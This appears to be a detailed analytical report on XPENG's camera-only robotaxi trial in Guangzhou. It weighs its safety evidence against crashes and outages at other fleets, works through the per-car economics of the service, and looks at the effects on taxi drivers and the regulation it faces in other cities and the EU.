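The most serious objection to driving without lidar is that the car loses an independent check on its cameras. If mud covers one camera, another may still have a pedestrian in view, but glare can affect several at once. The same network also interprets all the cameras' images, so if it doesn't recognise an overturned lorry, more pictures of the lorry may not help. Lidar would detect something solid in the lane, whatever it was. A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat also has no human to provide this check.

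Lidar has limits too. It can't read the colour of a traffic light, so a car with lidar still depends on its cameras at every junction. It also can't detect a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van, one of the situations VLA 2.0 had trouble with. If the robotaxi has radar, that could provide part of the missing check, though radar gives much less detail than lidar.

No independent test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the same car with and without lidar. XPENG's papers compare camera-based models with each other. Pony.ai's paid rides without staff in Nansha show that a robotaxi with lidar can work in Guangzhou, but not that it needs the lidar. Fleet crash records are more direct evidence, though the fleets also differ in roads, speeds and supervision. XPENG has good commercial reasons to rely on cameras, but it hasn't published evidence that they are enough for a driverless car.

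### Driving without prepared maps

XPENG opposes relying on high-definition maps mainly because they make expansion harder. A company that depends on them has to survey every street before offering rides there, and again when the street changes. Guangzhou keeps opening more roads to automated vehicles, so the work would be considerable even in one city. XPENG also wants to sell the robotaxi abroad, and Ian reported that the company considers a system without lidar or high-definition maps better suited to varied roads around the world.

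Maps can also be wrong. If roadworks have moved a lane since the last survey, the car has to recognise this and follow the new markings. So even a car with a map needs to be able to drive without it, at least for short stretches.

However, a map contains things that the cameras can't always detect. A lorry may hide a stop line or a sign, and snow or worn paint can hide lane markings. A map can also show that the car's lane will become a left-turn lane after the next junction. It provides another independent check as well. If the cameras detect no traffic light at a junction where the map has one, the mismatch means that something is wrong. XPENG's car lacks both this check and the one that lidar would provide.

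XPENG still uses some map data. Its models receive a route from ordinary navigation, and the sketch in *X-Mind* includes that route and the speed limit. The robotaxi doesn't have a detailed survey of each lane, so when the route turns right at the next junction, the car has to find the correct lane with its cameras.

The evidence that this works is thin and comes from XPENG. Internet Info Agency reported that the GX drove without a high-definition map in XPENG's campus video of February 2026. But a campus has slow traffic and few junctions, and a company chooses which videos to publish. XPENG also said that VLA 2.0 had increased the average distance between driver interventions on complex narrow roads by 13 times, but this was for its driver assistance, and it gave no starting figure. An increase from 1 to 13 kilometres, for example, would be useful to a private driver but far too little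 for a robotaxi.

YOYO's service area is too small to test the argument for expansion either. A company could easily map a few neighbourhoods of Guangzhou in detail, and a car can do well on streets where its developers have tested it for months. To support the argument, XPENG would have to show that its robotaxi drives as safely in a district where it hasn't driven before.

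## What is known about safety

XPENG has published how many test rides its robotaxi has completed, but not how far it has driven, how often a person had to step in, or whether it has crashed, so nobody outside the company can say how safely it drives. Other fleets have much longer records, but with different cars. A crash in Zhuzhou in December 2025 and an outage in Wuhan in March 2026 are also relevant to XPENG's plans. The outage reportedly led the authorities to stop issuing robotaxi permits for about three months.

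### XPENG's figures

The highest ride count XPENG has given, 2,200 in early October, is little evidence of how often the car makes dangerous mistakes. XPENG also hasn't claimed a crash-free record.

The company must have most of the missing numbers, since any developer needs to know when its car required help.

The demonstration operation may not lead to published safety figures. Monika's list of the data XPENG plans to collect includes no measure of safety, and 凤凰网科技 mentions no plan to report publicly how the cars handle abnormal situations.

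The ride count may also combine two quite different versions of the software. According to Gasgoo, He Xiaopeng said on the August earnings call that an upgrade at the end of the month would increase the on-board driving model's parameter count 3.5 times. At least 2,000 of the rides took place before then. If the robotaxi also received the upgrade, most of the reported rides used a model that XPENG has since replaced.

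### What the permit process tests

The robotaxi passed a closed-course test before receiving its January road-test permit, but no published record of the test's scenarios, pass mark or results has been found. It is also unclear which further tests, if any, Guangzhou required before approving the demonstration operation.

A closed course is good for finding basic faults, because testers can repeat a dangerous situation without endangering anyone. But they can repeat it only a limited number of times. A car that fails to stop for a dummy pedestrian in one run out of ten, on average, would still have about a 4 per cent chance of stopping in all 30 runs of a test. Real pedestrians also step out in ways the testers didn't plan.

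*Baidu, PonyAI among eight firms granted Shanghai Robotaxi licenses* (2025) reports that companies in Shanghai needed 5,000 kilometres of road testing without a safety intervention to qualify for licences to charge for driverless rides. This is stricter than Guangzhou's 2020 road-test rules, but meeting the requirement doesn't rule out that a car needs help about every 1,700 kilometres, a distance that a taxi driving 200 kilometres a day would cover in little more than a week.

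China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report, describes XPENG's licence as the last major test before a company can get approval for commercial operations. The licence therefore shows that Guangzhou considered the car safe enough to try out as a taxi, but the public can't examine the evidence for that decision.

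National checks are becoming stricter. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the authorities published a draft standard in September 2026 for testing whether automated cars obey traffic rules. It would become mandatory 12 months after its final publication. In August, four agencies began a year-long inspection campaign that covers whether carmakers have tested their automated driving adequately and kept the logs investigators would need after a crash.

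### What 2,200 rides can prove

Assume that the average ride was 10 kilometres, which makes 22,000 kilometres in total, and that no car crashed. XPENG has confirmed neither assumption.

If a car crashes at an average rate of r per kilometre, and crashes are independent, the probability of driving d kilometres without a crash is e^(−rd), which falls to 5 per cent when rd is about 3. After d crash-free kilometres, one can therefore exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only crash rates above about 3/d, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

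A distance of 22,000 kilometres can rule out only crash rates above one per 7,300 kilometres. At that rate, a taxi driving 200 kilometres a day would crash about every five weeks. No city would accept this rate, but XPENG's ride count is too small to rule it out.

Even a moderately dangerous car would probably complete 22,000 kilometres without a crash. If it crashed once every 50,000 kilometres on average, its chance of doing so would be 64 per cent.

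| Crash-free distance | Crash rates it excludes | Time for 100 cars driving 200 km a day each |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 km | Above one per 7,300 km | About a day |
| 220,000 km | Above one per 73,000 km | 11 days |
| 3 million km | Above one per million km | 5 months |
| 300 million km | Above one per 100 million km | 41 years |

XPENG would need to drive 3 million kilometres without a crash to rule out a rate above one crash per million kilometres. At 36 rides a day, roughly the minimum pace its August figure implies, that would take about 23 years. With a single crash, it would need about 4.7 million kilometres. The last row of the table shows why no company can use a small trial to establish how often its cars kill people.

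XPENG's cars have driven further than their passenger rides alone, because they have been on public roads since January and also drive to each pick-up point. But even ten times the passenger distance would rule out only crash rates above one per 73,000 kilometres.

The early rides had safety operators at the wheel, which makes the record harder to interpret. If the operators prevented nine crashes in ten, 22,000 kilometres without a crash would be no stronger evidence of the car's own safety than 2,200 crash-free kilometres without an operator.

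XPENG and the public could learn much more from 2,200 rides by counting interventions than by counting crashes, because interventions happen more often. Twenty interventions in 22,000 kilometres would put the true rate between one per 700 and one per 1,800 kilometres, which is precise enough to compare one software version with the next. The figures would need context, since a nervous operator takes over more often than a relaxed one, and many takeovers don't prevent a crash.

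### What other fleets have shown

Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the best-documented safety record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo researchers, studied 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars' crash rates with human drivers' rates in the same areas, derived from police records. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, and 92 per cent fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

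That distance is about 4,000 times the estimate for XPENG's rides. The comparison has weaknesses. Company researchers carried it out, police records miss many minor crashes by human drivers, and serious crashes are so rare that the 85 per cent figure has a wide margin of error. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that a robotaxi can be safer than human drivers where it operates.

The Waymo study doesn't show that XPENG's robotaxi is safe. Waymo's cars use lidar and detailed maps, which XPENG's don't, and Waymo tested for many years before it removed the drivers. Guangzhou's traffic is also different, particularly because of its many electric bicycles. XPENG can use Waymo's methods, such as counting crashes over a known distance and comparing the rate with that of human drivers on the same roads, but it needs results from its own cars.

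Chinese companies publish distances more readily than crash rates. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (潮涌AI, 2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, reports that Baidu's Apollo Go had driven more than 390 million kilometres by 31 October 2026. An earlier company report, cited in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (金融科技日报, 2026), put the total at more than 350 million kilometres, of which over 240 million were fully driverless. Neither article gives a crash count. The figure for tests in Guangzhou, where 20 companies had driven 26 million kilometres by July, also comes without one.

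Tesla's robotaxis in Austin are closer to XPENG's in that they rely on cameras without lidar. In one month, Tesla's cars hit trees, poles, buses and trucks, and struck a fixed object both head-on and in reverse, according to the Fortune article *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Gioino doesn't report how serious the crashes were or how far the cars drove, so a crash rate can't be calculated.

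A car that relies on cameras can hit a pole because it misjudges the distance, which is the main weakness of cameras, or because its software plans a poor path around something it has detected. Tesla's crashes are a reason to ask XPENG for figures on collisions with stationary objects, but they can't be used to predict those figures because the two companies use different software and cameras.

### The crash in Zhuzhou

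On 6 December 2025, a robotaxi belonging to the bike-sharing company Hello hit two people near a pedestrian crossing in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, and trapped one underneath. Bystanders and police lifted the car to free the victim, and both people went to hospital. Hello had entered the robotaxi business only that June and begun trials in Zhuzhou in August, according to Zhou and Lin in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*.

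No official cause is publicly known. Residents told Zhou and Lin that days of street sprinkling had left the roads slick, which could have lengthened the braking distance, but nobody has shown that this contributed. Police later collected evidence from Hello and commissioned technical tests of the car, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Without the results, other companies can't tell whether the car failed to detect the pedestrians, misjudged their movement or braked too late.

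A week earlier, a passenger had complained that another Hello car hit a vehicle on 28 November and drove on for about 200 metres to her destination. She noticed no sign of remote intervention, although customer service later told her that a safety operator had intervened. If her account is right, either the car didn't detect the collision or someone let it continue. XPENG would need to prevent both failures. A count of completed orders could include such a trip as a success.

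Hello cooperated with the investigation and suspended its service in Zhuzhou, Zhang reported in *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou*. The city suspended all driverless vehicles, according to 赵 (2026) in *哈啰Robotaxi再获1亿美元融资，投后估值近30亿美元，两轮出行巨头能否在自动驾驶赛道突围？*. An analyst told 赵 that Hello had expanded faster than it had validated its safety. Hello has since deployed a new model, the HR1, first in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, the city where XPENG has its approval.

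The industry worried that the crash would bring tighter regulation, according to Caixin Global's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025). But there is no sign that the crash led to a nationwide halt in permits, and the industry ministry approved its first Level 3 cars the same month.

American investigators have disclosed more about a comparable crash, in which a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published an account before finishing its investigation, which lets outsiders check both the driving and the response. The car had been travelling at 17 miles (27 kilometres) per hour and braked, but still struck the child near its front-right headlamp. The child had minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

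### The outage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis across Wuhan stopped in the road and couldn't move. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was injured, while a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stationary cars.

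*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours because the car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. The passenger couldn't reach customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car mentioned a "network issue". The doors opened, but traffic was passing so close that the passenger stayed inside. The car moved off the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency call system responded.

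The cars most likely stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A commentary on the news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), states the lost connection as fact and adds that it triggered the cars' minimal-risk response, which was to stop where they were. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised to publish its findings, but Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause by early September.

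If this explanation is right, each car may have done what its designers intended. Stopping in the lane can be reasonable when one car has a serious fault, but when a hundred cars do it at once, some of them on elevated roads, they block roads across the city and expose their passengers to traffic. Zhu said the cars should ideally have been able to pull over.

China's mandatory safety standard covers lost connections, but it applies only from July 2027, months after XPENG plans to open its robotaxi service to the public. According to 数智研究社, the draft sent for approval in June required the car to respond safely by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

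Something similar had happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic signals. Waymo had 800 to 1,000 cars in the city, and they blocked roads and hindered emergency vehicles, according to Gioino. Waymo later updated its software. Baidu and Waymo use different systems, and the two events probably had different triggers, but in both cases many cars responded to one problem in the same way at the same time.

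### The halt in new permits

In April 2026, China stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Star, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The suspension prevented companies from adding robotaxis, starting new test projects or expanding to new cities. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, also told cities with robotaxi pilots to review their own safety and strengthen monitoring.

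Reuters couldn't immediately verify the halt, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, and the ministries didn't comment. But 潮涌AI cites a separate Caixin report that regulators had ordered the industry to inspect itself and that several companies' expansion had slowed. The halt therefore probably happened, though its exact terms are less certain.

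Some cities began issuing permits again after the national review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go returned to Wuhan more slowly. Users reported in August that they could book cars in some outer districts, and in November local authorities said the company was running road tests there to prepare for a phased return to commercial service.

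XPENG received its road-test permit before the halt. Its permission for remote testing and its approval for the demonstration operation came afterward. Guangzhou may well have examined these two later applications more closely, especially XPENG's plans for handling a lost connection, but XPENG hasn't said whether the city asked for new tests or how the robotaxi performed in any.

### What a small launch can reveal

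A staged launch works well for finding mistakes that a single car makes often. If the robotaxi stops too far from the kerb on one trip in 50, or brakes for shadows every few hundred kilometres, XPENG will find out within weeks. Invited passengers can report these problems, and engineers can correct them before more people use the service.

The trial is much worse at exposing rare mistakes than common ones. A child running out from behind a van during a downpour may not occur once in the first 22,000 kilometres. Removing the invitation codes would add rides, but XPENG would also need to operate in more districts, at more hours and in more kinds of weather to find out how the car handles new conditions. Simulation can help, but only with situations the engineers have thought of.

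Failures that stop a whole fleet are different because they depend on what the cars share, such as software, servers and a mobile network. A fleet of ten cars can reveal that a lost connection stops them all, but not how badly this would affect a city. Suppose there are ten staff, and each needs ten minutes to deal with a stranded car. They could help every passenger in a ten-car fleet within ten minutes, but the last passenger in a 100-car fleet would wait 100 minutes, almost as long as the passenger on the ring road in Wuhan.

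XPENG could rehearse such a failure by cutting the connection while the cars are driving on a closed course, then on quiet roads with safety operators on board. It could also simulate a hundred simultaneous calls for help and measure how long its staff take to answer them. These exercises would be more useful preparation for a large service than several thousand more uneventful rides. It is unknown whether XPENG has run any.

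### The case for and against testing on public roads

Supporters of staged approval argue that a robotaxi must eventually drive in real traffic, because no test course or simulator can reproduce everything that happens on a road. Starting small limits the harm if the car is worse than expected. A car that crashes once every 50,000 kilometres would average less than one crash over XPENG's first 22,000 kilometres, but a fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would average four crashes a day.

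Delay could also lead to more deaths if robotaxis become much safer than people. Tony Han, the chief executive of WeRide, has predicted that automated vehicles will be ten times safer than human drivers within a decade, though probably never completely safe. Han sells robotaxis, so the forecast deserves some scepticism, but Waymo's results make a large improvement plausible.

The main objection is that some of the people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to it. Passengers with an invitation code choose to ride, but a cyclist in the next lane hasn't chosen to take part in the trial and may not even know that the car is driving itself. In October, the industry ministry proposed blue-green lights to identify cars driving at Level 3 or above, but these are not yet compulsory. Passengers' consent is also poorly informed, because XPENG publishes no crash or intervention figures. China Economic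 Review reports that the licence allows the company to carry paying passengers.

Robotaxis also burden public services in ways that crash records don't show. After the San Francisco power cut, the city's head of emergency management complained that police and rescue workers had to move Waymo's cars, which made them "default roadside assistance". In Wuhan, traffic police had to go out to the stranded cars.

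A common defence of public-road trials is that cities already let learner drivers practise without asking every cyclist for consent. The comparison supports trials with a safety operator at the wheel, who does much the same job as a driving instructor, but it is weaker when the driver's seat is empty. A software fault can also affect every car in the fleet at once, while a learner's bad habit affects only one car.

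Staged approval is better than keeping robotaxis on test courses indefinitely or letting a company launch a thousand at once. But it protects other road users only if a company has to show good results at one stage before it moves to the next. Guangzhou's 2020 rules required this to a modest extent, by making access to harder roads depend on distance driven and takeovers. If similar conditions apply to XPENG now, they aren't public. The company could answer much of the objection by publishing its distance driven, interventions and crashes before it carries paying passengers with the driver's seat empty.

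## Who runs the service and who earns from it

XPENG wants other companies to run robotaxi fleets with its cars. It would supply the vehicle, the driving software and the AI, and a partner in each city would run the service with its own staff and depots. In Guangzhou, XPENG appears to be running the cars itself for now, to find out what the service costs before it asks partners to pay for one.

### Three sources of income

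XPENG plans to earn money by selling the cars, charging for technology services and taking a share of the fares. According to 凤凰网科技, He Xiaopeng told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that XPENG wouldn't copy Waymo, which runs its own fleet.

XPENG would receive the price of the car whether or not anyone rides in it, but the profit is modest. Its gross margin on vehicles, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *何小鹏连定7大目标冲盈利！海外冲击10万年销，明年要靠卖技术赚钱* (郭, 2026). XPENG hasn't published a price for the robotaxi. If it sold for 300,000 yuan, XPENG would make a one-time gross profit of about 39,000 yuan per car at that margin.

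Selling technology is more profitable. XPENG's "services and other" business, which includes development work for Volkswagen, had a gross margin of 67.1 per cent in the same quarter. It produced 11 per cent of revenue but almost 40 per cent of gross profit. This profitability explains why XPENG would rather sell technology than run a taxi service, though the category includes several kinds of income and robotaxi fees might have a lower margin.

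XPENG would collect its share of fares over the life of the car. If a robotaxi took in 450 yuan a day and XPENG kept a tenth, it would collect about 82,000 yuan over five years, twice its margin on the sale of the car. XPENG hasn't disclosed what share it wants.

The partner would buy the cars, pay for electricity, cleaning and staff, and lose money if too few people rode. XPENG could afford its own fleet, since it had 45.4 billion yuan in cash at the end of September and 1,000 cars at the assumed price would cost 300 million yuan. But it lost 870 million yuan in the quarter. Yicai Global's *Xpeng Gains Despite Widening Loss in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that this was more than double the loss of a year earlier, though 35 per cent less than in the previous quarter. He has made profit and positive cash flow in the car business a priority, and a large fleet would reduce both at first.

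He also wants to let individuals and small businesses earn money from robotaxis if the rules allow it, according to 快科技's *小鹏Robotaxi再放大招！终端市场定制车型YOYO01官宣：2027年发布* (2026). Someone who owned a single robotaxi would take on a lot of risk. They would earn nothing from it while it was being repaired, and if they counted as the operator, they could have to pay compensation after a crash before recovering the money from XPENG.

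### Who operates the Guangzhou cars now

XPENG's own robotaxi unit almost certainly operates the robotaxis. The company set up the unit in March partly to run the service, passengers book through XPENG's mini-program, and no report names an outside operator. XPENG may still have hired local firms for jobs such as cleaning and charging. It could also be relying on another company's transport licence, an arrangement that Shanghai's 2021 draft rules allowed in that city.

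Accounts of He's policy differ on whether this is an exception. Guangzhou Daily wrote that XPENG doesn't directly take on large-scale fleet operations, which leaves room for a small trial fleet. In November, National Business Daily's website, 每经网, reported that XPENG takes no direct part in running fleets, without the qualifier "large-scale". Guangzhou Daily's version fits what is happening in Guangzhou. XPENG hasn't said whether it will hand the fleet there to a partner.

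### Amap and the European platforms

XPENG had named Amap its first "global ecosystem partner" by December 2025, according to Monika (2025). Amap is a Chinese navigation app, owned by Alibaba, that also lets people order cars from many ride-hailing companies. It could therefore send passengers to YOYO without operating any cars itself.

That is the most likely role for Amap, but XPENG hasn't published the terms. 快科技's report on the launch of YOYO in October mentioned the partnership, but the only booking method it gave was XPENG's own mini-program. None of the reports found describes a YOYO ride ordered through Amap.

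If Amap supplies passengers, it will probably want a commission too. If Amap and XPENG each took 10 per cent of a 30-yuan fare, the company running the car would keep 24 yuan and pay all the running costs from it.

The talks in Europe are at an earlier stage. At the Paris Motor Show in October, He said XPENG was in detailed discussions with several leading European mobility platforms, but 凤凰网科技 noted that the company's material named no partners or dates. In July, He had said there were several dozen potential partners, more than half of them outside China. XPENG has since formed a business development team for the whole group.

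In November, XPENG described its offer as 可拎包部署, a play on the term for furnished flats that a tenant can move into with just a suitcase (凤凰网科技). XPENG was promising that a partner wouldn't have to develop anything itself, though the partner would still need depots, chargers, staff and permits.

### What the trial will measure

XPENG plans to gather data on vehicle utilisation, dispatch efficiency, service costs and fleet management. A partner would want all four before buying cars.

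Utilisation is the share of the day a car spends carrying paying passengers. Higher utilisation lowers the cost of each ride because much of the cost is the same whether the car is busy or parked. If depreciation and insurance come to 205 yuan a day, they add about 14 yuan to the cost of each ride at 15 rides a day, but 41 yuan at five.

Dispatch determines which car collects which passenger and where the empty cars wait. Driving an extra two kilometres to reach each passenger uses very little electricity but takes six minutes at 20 kilometres per hour. Over 15 rides, that adds up to an hour and a half, in which the car could have carried two or three more passengers.

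Service costs include charging, cleaning, customer support and remote help. Fares are low, so a single problem can wipe out the profit from several rides. If an employee spends an hour travelling to a stuck car and back, their wages for that hour may exceed the fare.

Fleet management covers repairs, charging schedules and moving cars to where people need them. If a tenth of the fleet is in the workshop at any given time, revenue from the other cars has to pay for the whole fleet.

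XPENG should learn more from the trial about costs than about demand. People with an invitation code may ride out of curiosity, so XPENG will get better evidence of demand once anyone can book and the novelty has worn off.

### Could a car break even in 2027?

He expects the Guangzhou business to break even per car in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. Breaking even per car normally means a car's fares cover its running costs and loss of value, but not research or head-office costs. He gave no fare, number of rides or cost per car, so outsiders can't check the forecast directly.

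A rough daily account shows what it would take. It uses Guangzhou's taxi fares and assumes 15 trips a day, the most Pony.ai's cars have made in the city. Meters there have charged 12 yuan for the first three kilometres and 2.6 yuan for each further kilometre, so a 10-kilometre ride costs about 30 yuan. The limit of three cars per remote operator comes from the rules in Shanghai and Jiangmen. The other figures are assumptions.

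| Yuan per car per day | Basis | Safety operator in the car | One remote operator per 3 cars | One remote operator per 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | 15 rides at 30 yuan; average length assumed | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Depreciation | Assumed: 300,000 yuan over five years | −164 | −164 | −164 |
| Electricity | Assumed: 200 km, 40 kWh at 1 yuan | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Cleaning and repairs | Assumed | −30 | −30 | −30 |
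| Insurance | Assumed: 15,000 yuan a year | −41 | −41 | −41 |
| Operators | Assumed: two shifts at 300 yuan each | −600 | −200 | −30 |
| **Result** | | **−425** | **−25** | **+145** |

With a safety operator on board, the car loses almost as much as it takes in fares. It would need about 31 rides a day to break even, or one every half hour for 16 hours. Moving the operator from the driver's seat to the passenger seat saves nothing, because the company still pays the same wage. The rides that XPENG began in November with the driver's seat empty save money only if nobody from the company is in the car.

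In this account, a car without an operator still loses 25 yuan a day if each remote worker may supervise only three cars, but makes 145 yuan a day if each supervises 20. If Guangzhou has a limit like Shanghai's, that limit could matter more to XPENG's partners than the price of the car.

He Xiaopeng's forecast of breaking even in 2027 depends on XPENG's other target for that year, carrying passengers without a safety operator. If XPENG reaches that target only in December, it will have almost no time left to break even that year. The forecast is plausible if XPENG removes the operators early in the year, demand is strong and one person can supervise many cars. XPENG hasn't yet shown any of these in public.

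The account also overstates the profit of the company running the cars. It leaves out parking, tax, customer support and XPENG's fees, and it assumes that every car works every day. If XPENG and a booking platform each took a tenth of the fares, the 145 yuan would fall to 55, before any separate technology fee. XPENG could therefore make money while its partner barely broke even.

He also told The Wall Street Journal that a few hundred robotaxis would be enough to break even in a smaller city. This suggests he was counting some costs that a whole fleet shares, such as a depot. A partner that started with 20 cars could lose money even if each car covered its own costs.

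Even a profitable fleet would be a small business for XPENG at first. A thousand cars that each made 145 yuan a day would bring in about 53 million yuan a year. XPENG spends more than that on research and development every two days.

### What rivals have achieved

Pony.ai reported breaking even per vehicle with its newest cars in Guangzhou in November 2025. Each car averaged 23 orders and 299 yuan in net revenue a day. That is 13 yuan per order, less than half the fare assumed above. The trips may have been short, or Pony.ai may have given large discounts.

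If a YOYO car brought in 299 yuan a day, it would lose 6 yuan a day in the best column of the table and 176 yuan with one remote operator for every three cars. The first result is close to what Pony.ai reported, so the assumptions look reasonable, although Pony.ai may divide up its costs quite differently. The forecast by He is therefore realistic for the city, but XPENG would reach the goal about two years after a local competitor.

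Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis at the time and aimed for more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. The company as a whole still lost more than 60 million dollars that quarter because income from the cars didn't cover its development costs. Like XPENG, which wants others to own the fleet, Pony.ai had begun working with partners who pay for the vehicles.

WeRide had nearly 750 robotaxis in the autumn of 2025. The company said each of its cars in Abu Dhabi could break even once it ran without staff on board. Fares there are much higher than in Guangzhou, which may be one reason XPENG also wants to expand abroad.

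Baidu had more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars by 2025 and put the price of its RT6 model at about 200,000 yuan. It also said its cars in Wuhan had broken even, but the service there stopped for months after the March 2026 outage. On the assumptions above, a parked robotaxi still costs about 205 yuan a day in depreciation and insurance, so one serious failure can erase the small profits of a long period.

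These figures are about a year old, and the fleets have probably changed a good deal since. XPENG hasn't published its fleet size, the cost of its robotaxi or its income per car.

ifanr, a Chinese technology site, argued after XPENG's technology day that a mass-produced car without expensive sensors could upset the business models of companies that rely on costly hardware. The argument would have been stronger a few years ago. Baidu had already brought its car down to about 200,000 yuan with lidar on board. And if XPENG could make its robotaxi 100,000 yuan cheaper than a rival's, it would save about 55 yuan a day over five years, whereas going from three to 20 cars per remote operator saves 170.

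XPENG more plausibly has an advantage in production. It already builds the GX for private buyers and delivered more than 20,000 of them in the third quarter, according to 黄 (2026), in *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布*. If partners ordered 1,000 robotaxis, XPENG could probably build them without a new factory. Its rivals have to arrange such orders with a carmaker.

### The targets after the third quarter

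XPENG set out its latest timetable with its results on 16 November. It plans to develop a service in Guangzhou that others can copy, starting in the fourth quarter of 2026, and to supply complete packages to partners in 2027. It plans to begin large-scale expansion abroad in 2028, 黄 reports. He hopes the business will grow exponentially over the next three years, but without a starting number, that doesn't show how large it would become.

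This looks slightly more cautious than the August plan. He Xiaopeng said then that XPENG would work with leading mobility platforms to expand the business in major cities in China and abroad in 2027 (乐天, *何小鹏：小鹏Robotaxi完成超2千次内测订单 明年无安全员载客运营*, 2026). The expansion may have slipped by a year, or his August statement may have referred to a few early projects and his November one to a much larger rollout. The second reading would also explain why EconoTimes' *XPeng Targets 2027 Global Robotaxi Launch Amid Overseas Expansion* (2026) gives 2027 as the year of the global launch.

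On its November 2025 earnings call, XPENG declined to forecast robotaxi revenue and expected little of it in the short term, according to a summary in StatementDog's *Xpeng Inc (XPEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. A year later, 郭 and 黄 report no separate figure for robotaxi revenue in the company's results. XPENG expects a new unit that sells its chips, AI models and vehicle technology to other companies to start earning money in 2027. That income would be separate from robotaxi revenue and could arrive well before any of it.

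### Taxi and ride-hailing drivers

YOYO is too small to have noticeably affected drivers in Guangzhou. Even at its busiest known pace, it did about as much work as two or three taxis. No study of how robotaxis affect drivers' incomes in the city has been found.

A large fleet, however, would remove more shifts than it created. If 100 robotaxis replaced 100 taxis that each ran two shifts a day, 200 driving shifts would disappear. The fleet would create about 67 remote-operator shifts with one operator per three cars, or only ten with one per 20 cars. Robotaxis would also need some cleaning and repairs, but taxis already do. The savings that make the service profitable are largely drivers' wages, so a company can't easily promise both a good return and as many jobs as before.

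In 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan asked the authorities to restrict Apollo Go's robotaxis because they were taking work from its drivers. Wuhan had several hundred robotaxis at the time, many more than XPENG probably has in Guangzhou now.

In the coverage of the approval, neither XPENG nor the city has addressed how robotaxis would affect taxi drivers. Guangzhou Daily commented on the benefits for local carmakers, AI companies and transport services but didn't mention drivers. He Xiaopeng's idea of letting individuals own robotaxis could give some drivers another way to earn a living. But a driver who rents a taxi today would first have to find the money for a car, and then compete with companies that can spread their costs over hundreds of cars.

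### Other cities and Europe

The Guangzhou approval has no legal force in other cities, so XPENG or its partner would have to apply again in each one. As far as is known, this also applies to the five neighbouring cities that recognise Guangzhou's test permits.

The approval can still serve as evidence when XPENG applies to operate elsewhere. Other authorities may shorten their own tests for a company that already has a permit, as Guangzhou's 2020 rules did. Officials will probably also want to see how the cars performed in Guangzhou, and a good record of trips and incidents would help XPENG's applications more than the approval itself.

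The Guangzhou approval counts for even less in Europe. Under a 2022 EU regulation, a national authority must examine a fully automated vehicle's driving system and the manufacturer's safety evidence before approving the vehicle. Member states then decide where such cars may drive and what transport services they may provide. XPENG could submit data from Guangzhou, but it would also have to show that the car can handle European signs, traffic rules and road users.

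XPENG's current tests in Europe are of driver assistance in private cars. The company has tested its system in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and in November it began offering test rides to the public in Paris, ifanr reports. It hopes to get its first EU permission for driver assistance on city streets in 2027. That permission wouldn't allow XPENG's partners to run a robotaxi, but the tests give XPENG experience of European streets.
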